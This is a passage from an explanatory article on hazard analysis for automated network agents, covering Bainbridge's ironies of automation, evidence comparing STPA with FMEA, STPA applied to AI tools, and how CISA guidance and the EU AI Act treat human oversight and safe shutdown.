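The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial plants and aircraft, explains why people do badly in this role. Bainbridge observed that designers automate a process partly because they consider operators unreliable, but leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator is usually left to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

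Watching is hard because people cannot stay alert for long when almost nothing happens. Bainbridge cited research that put the limit at about half an hour. The job is also contradictory, because the company installed the computer to make certain decisions better or faster than a person can, yet it asks a person to judge whether those decisions are right.

Taking over requires skills that fade without use. Someone who runs a process every day makes small corrections at the right time, while someone out of practice tends to overcorrect. The operator also takes over when something is already wrong, which demands more skill than normal running. Bainbridge added that the first people to supervise an automated plant had often learned by running it manually, an advantage their successors would lack.

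A person taking over also needs to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge reported that operators of manual plants arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An on-call engineer woken at 1:15 a.m. does not have that time. The engineer has to find out which routes the agent withdrew, whether B failed or another job drained it, and whether a crew has A open. Automation can also hide gradual deterioration by compensating for it. If an agent kept moving traffic away from a failing line, engineers might learn of the fault only when no spare capacity remained.

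Bainbridge recommended practice and better displays. Operators could run the process by hand for a short time on each shift, or train on a simulator, although a simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has imagined. In the example, engineers might carry out two of the 40 nightly drains themselves, through the gate, and the gate could keep a plain list of every drained router and the reason. The company would be accepting a few small human errors in manual drains to keep the ability to handle a large one. Bainbridge argued from studies of operators and did not test her ideas on networks. She concluded that the most successful automation, which seldom needs a person, may require the greatest investment in training.

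### How STPA compares with older methods

According to Leveson and Thomas, STPA has been compared with older methods many times, and each time STPA found every scenario the older methods found, and many more, at much lower cost. Studies by other researchers support part of this claim.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, divided 21 students into three groups. Every group used STPA, fault trees, and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) once each, on software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and aircraft collision warnings. STPA produced 44% of the safety requirements the groups reported, FMEA 33% and fault trees 23%. STPA also took the longest, averaging 116 minutes compared with 94 for FMEA and 88 for fault trees, but it still produced about 10% more requirements per minute than FMEA.

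The three shares add up to 100%, so they measure how much each method produced, not how many real dangers it missed. The result also comes from only nine group reports. Each session was fixed at two hours, and the STPA groups used nearly all of that time, so they might have found more with longer sessions.

An analysis of a car's collision avoidance system contradicts the claim that STPA finds everything the older methods do. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) found 21 hazards with FMEA and 22 with STPA, for a total of 30 different hazards. FMEA alone found eight of them. For hazards found only by STPA, a diagram in the paper shows 9 and a table shows 11. The table is probably right, because two of STPA's hazards each matched two of FMEA's, which the diagram does not reflect.

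Sulaman and colleagues classed two of the 11 hazards that only STPA found as interactions between components, and none of those that only FMEA found. This fits the purpose of STPA, but two is a small number. STPA also gave more detailed causes for the hazards that both methods found, particularly delayed or missing messages.

*Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat* (2018) reports that STPA, extended to cover security, could take longer than a method based on FMEA but helped analysts identify more hazards. Teikari's 2014 review of hazard analysis for nuclear control systems describes early experience with STPA as very positive and reports that in some systems it had revealed faults that older methods had missed. Together these studies suggest that STPA is a good addition to FMEA, especially for software, but they do not justify replacing FMEA or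 support the claim that STPA is cheaper.

### Use at Google and on AI systems

Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that Google has applied STPA to some of its most complex systems. Each analysis took engineer-weeks, and together they revealed hundreds of scenarios that had not yet caused an outage. The engineers found that teams often understood the feedback to a controller less well than its commands. In the quota program, people had focused more on the formula for adjusting quotas than on the complicated calculation of current use that fed it.

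The quota example does not prove that STPA predicts outages. Falzone and Treynor Sloss do not make clear whether engineers analysed the program before or after the 2021 outage, and anyone analysing it afterwards would have known where to look. They write that Google has since anticipated similar problems in many other systems, but they give no comparison, such as the number of outages in systems that Google analysed and in similar ones that it did not. Google also uses a companion method, CAST, to investigate past incidents, including one in which Google Maps showed cities under the wrong names.

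Some researchers apply STPA to AI systems. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* does so for the most capable models, and *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) cites it along with the handbook. Others use language models to carry out STPA. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) presents software that links each requirement to the hazard and loss behind it and uses a language model to help produce the many documents STPA requires.

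*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) combines the two by applying STPA to an AI tool for safety analysis. The controllers in this analysis include the language model, the programs that check its output, and the engineer on call. If a company used the same language model to run its network and to analyse the hazards of doing so, the analysis could miss the situations in which the agent goes wrong. Applying STPA to the analysis tool addresses this risk.

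### Effort, probabilities and completeness

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* describes STPA as "systematic, exhaustive, and tedious" and identifies the effort it takes as the main obstacle to wider use. The route agent has two actions, each of which can be unsafe in four ways, so there are eight combinations to consider. A modest network of five controllers with four actions each has 80. Falzone and Treynor Sloss look for causes under four headings, so the analysts would have 320 places to search, many of them with several contexts. That much work is probably worthwhile for a program that can disconnect a data centre, but not for one that drafts maintenance notices.

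STPA also gives no probabilities. In FMEA as Sulaman and colleagues used it, analysts score each failure from 1 to 5 for severity, probability and detectability, then multiply the scores to set priorities, a step STPA lacks. Leveson and Thomas object that such figures assume random failures, whereas software and people do not fail at random. The scores can also mislead because, with equal detectability, a catastrophe with a very low probability (5 × 1) scores the same as a harmless event with a very high one (1 × 5).

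Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking results by the severity of the losses, but an owner who cannot pay for every safeguard also needs to know how likely each loss is. The failure rate of router B is measurable, and it showed that the four hours of maintenance were more dangerous than the 11 minutes before them. STPA finds both scenarios but does not show which matters more. It is therefore reasonable to find the scenarios with STPA and then estimate their probabilities separately wherever data exist.

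There is also no proof that an analysis is complete. The proof that Leveson and Thomas claim covers the four types of unsafe action, but not contexts or causes. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) includes flawed assumptions among the problems that STPA can help engineers anticipate, but the analysts' drawing also contains assumptions. Analysts who assumed that B announced all 40 blocks would probably miss the agent's dependence on the twentieth. The drawing shows who controls what, but Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that it does not usually capture physical proximity. If the fibres of A and B ran through the same trench, one digger could cut both, and the control loops would not show that risk.

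### Official guidance and law

In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies in several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and circuit breakers. The agencies advise owners to learn how AI can fail, decide whether their plant has a good reason to use it, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and ways to fail safely. They advise against letting large language models make safety decisions in such plants. Like Bainbridge, they also warn that operators who rely on automation may lose their skills.

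The guidance is not binding, and it leaves owners to work out constraints as specific as those in the example. It would not apply directly to a network that serves only a shopping website, but it would be relevant if the same routers carried commands to electricity substations.

The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, is law. It classes an AI system as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The duties on such systems were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

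It is unclear whether the Act would cover the route agent. Its preamble describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people's health and safety, but that are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. An agent that drains routers for routine maintenance might not fit this description, even if its mistakes could disconnect a hospital. An owner who relied only on the legal category could therefore fail to examine a dangerous controller.

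If the Act does apply, the company that supplies the agent must manage the agent's risks throughout its life, make it keep logs automatically, and design it so that people can oversee it. The company that uses the agent must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act also requires the supplier to help these people stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

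People overseeing the system must also be able to halt it in a safe state, using a stop button or a similar procedure. For the route agent, a button that only ended the program could leave a drain half finished, which is the fourth unsafe action in the analysis. A suitable button would make the gate refuse new drains and either complete or reverse the current one.
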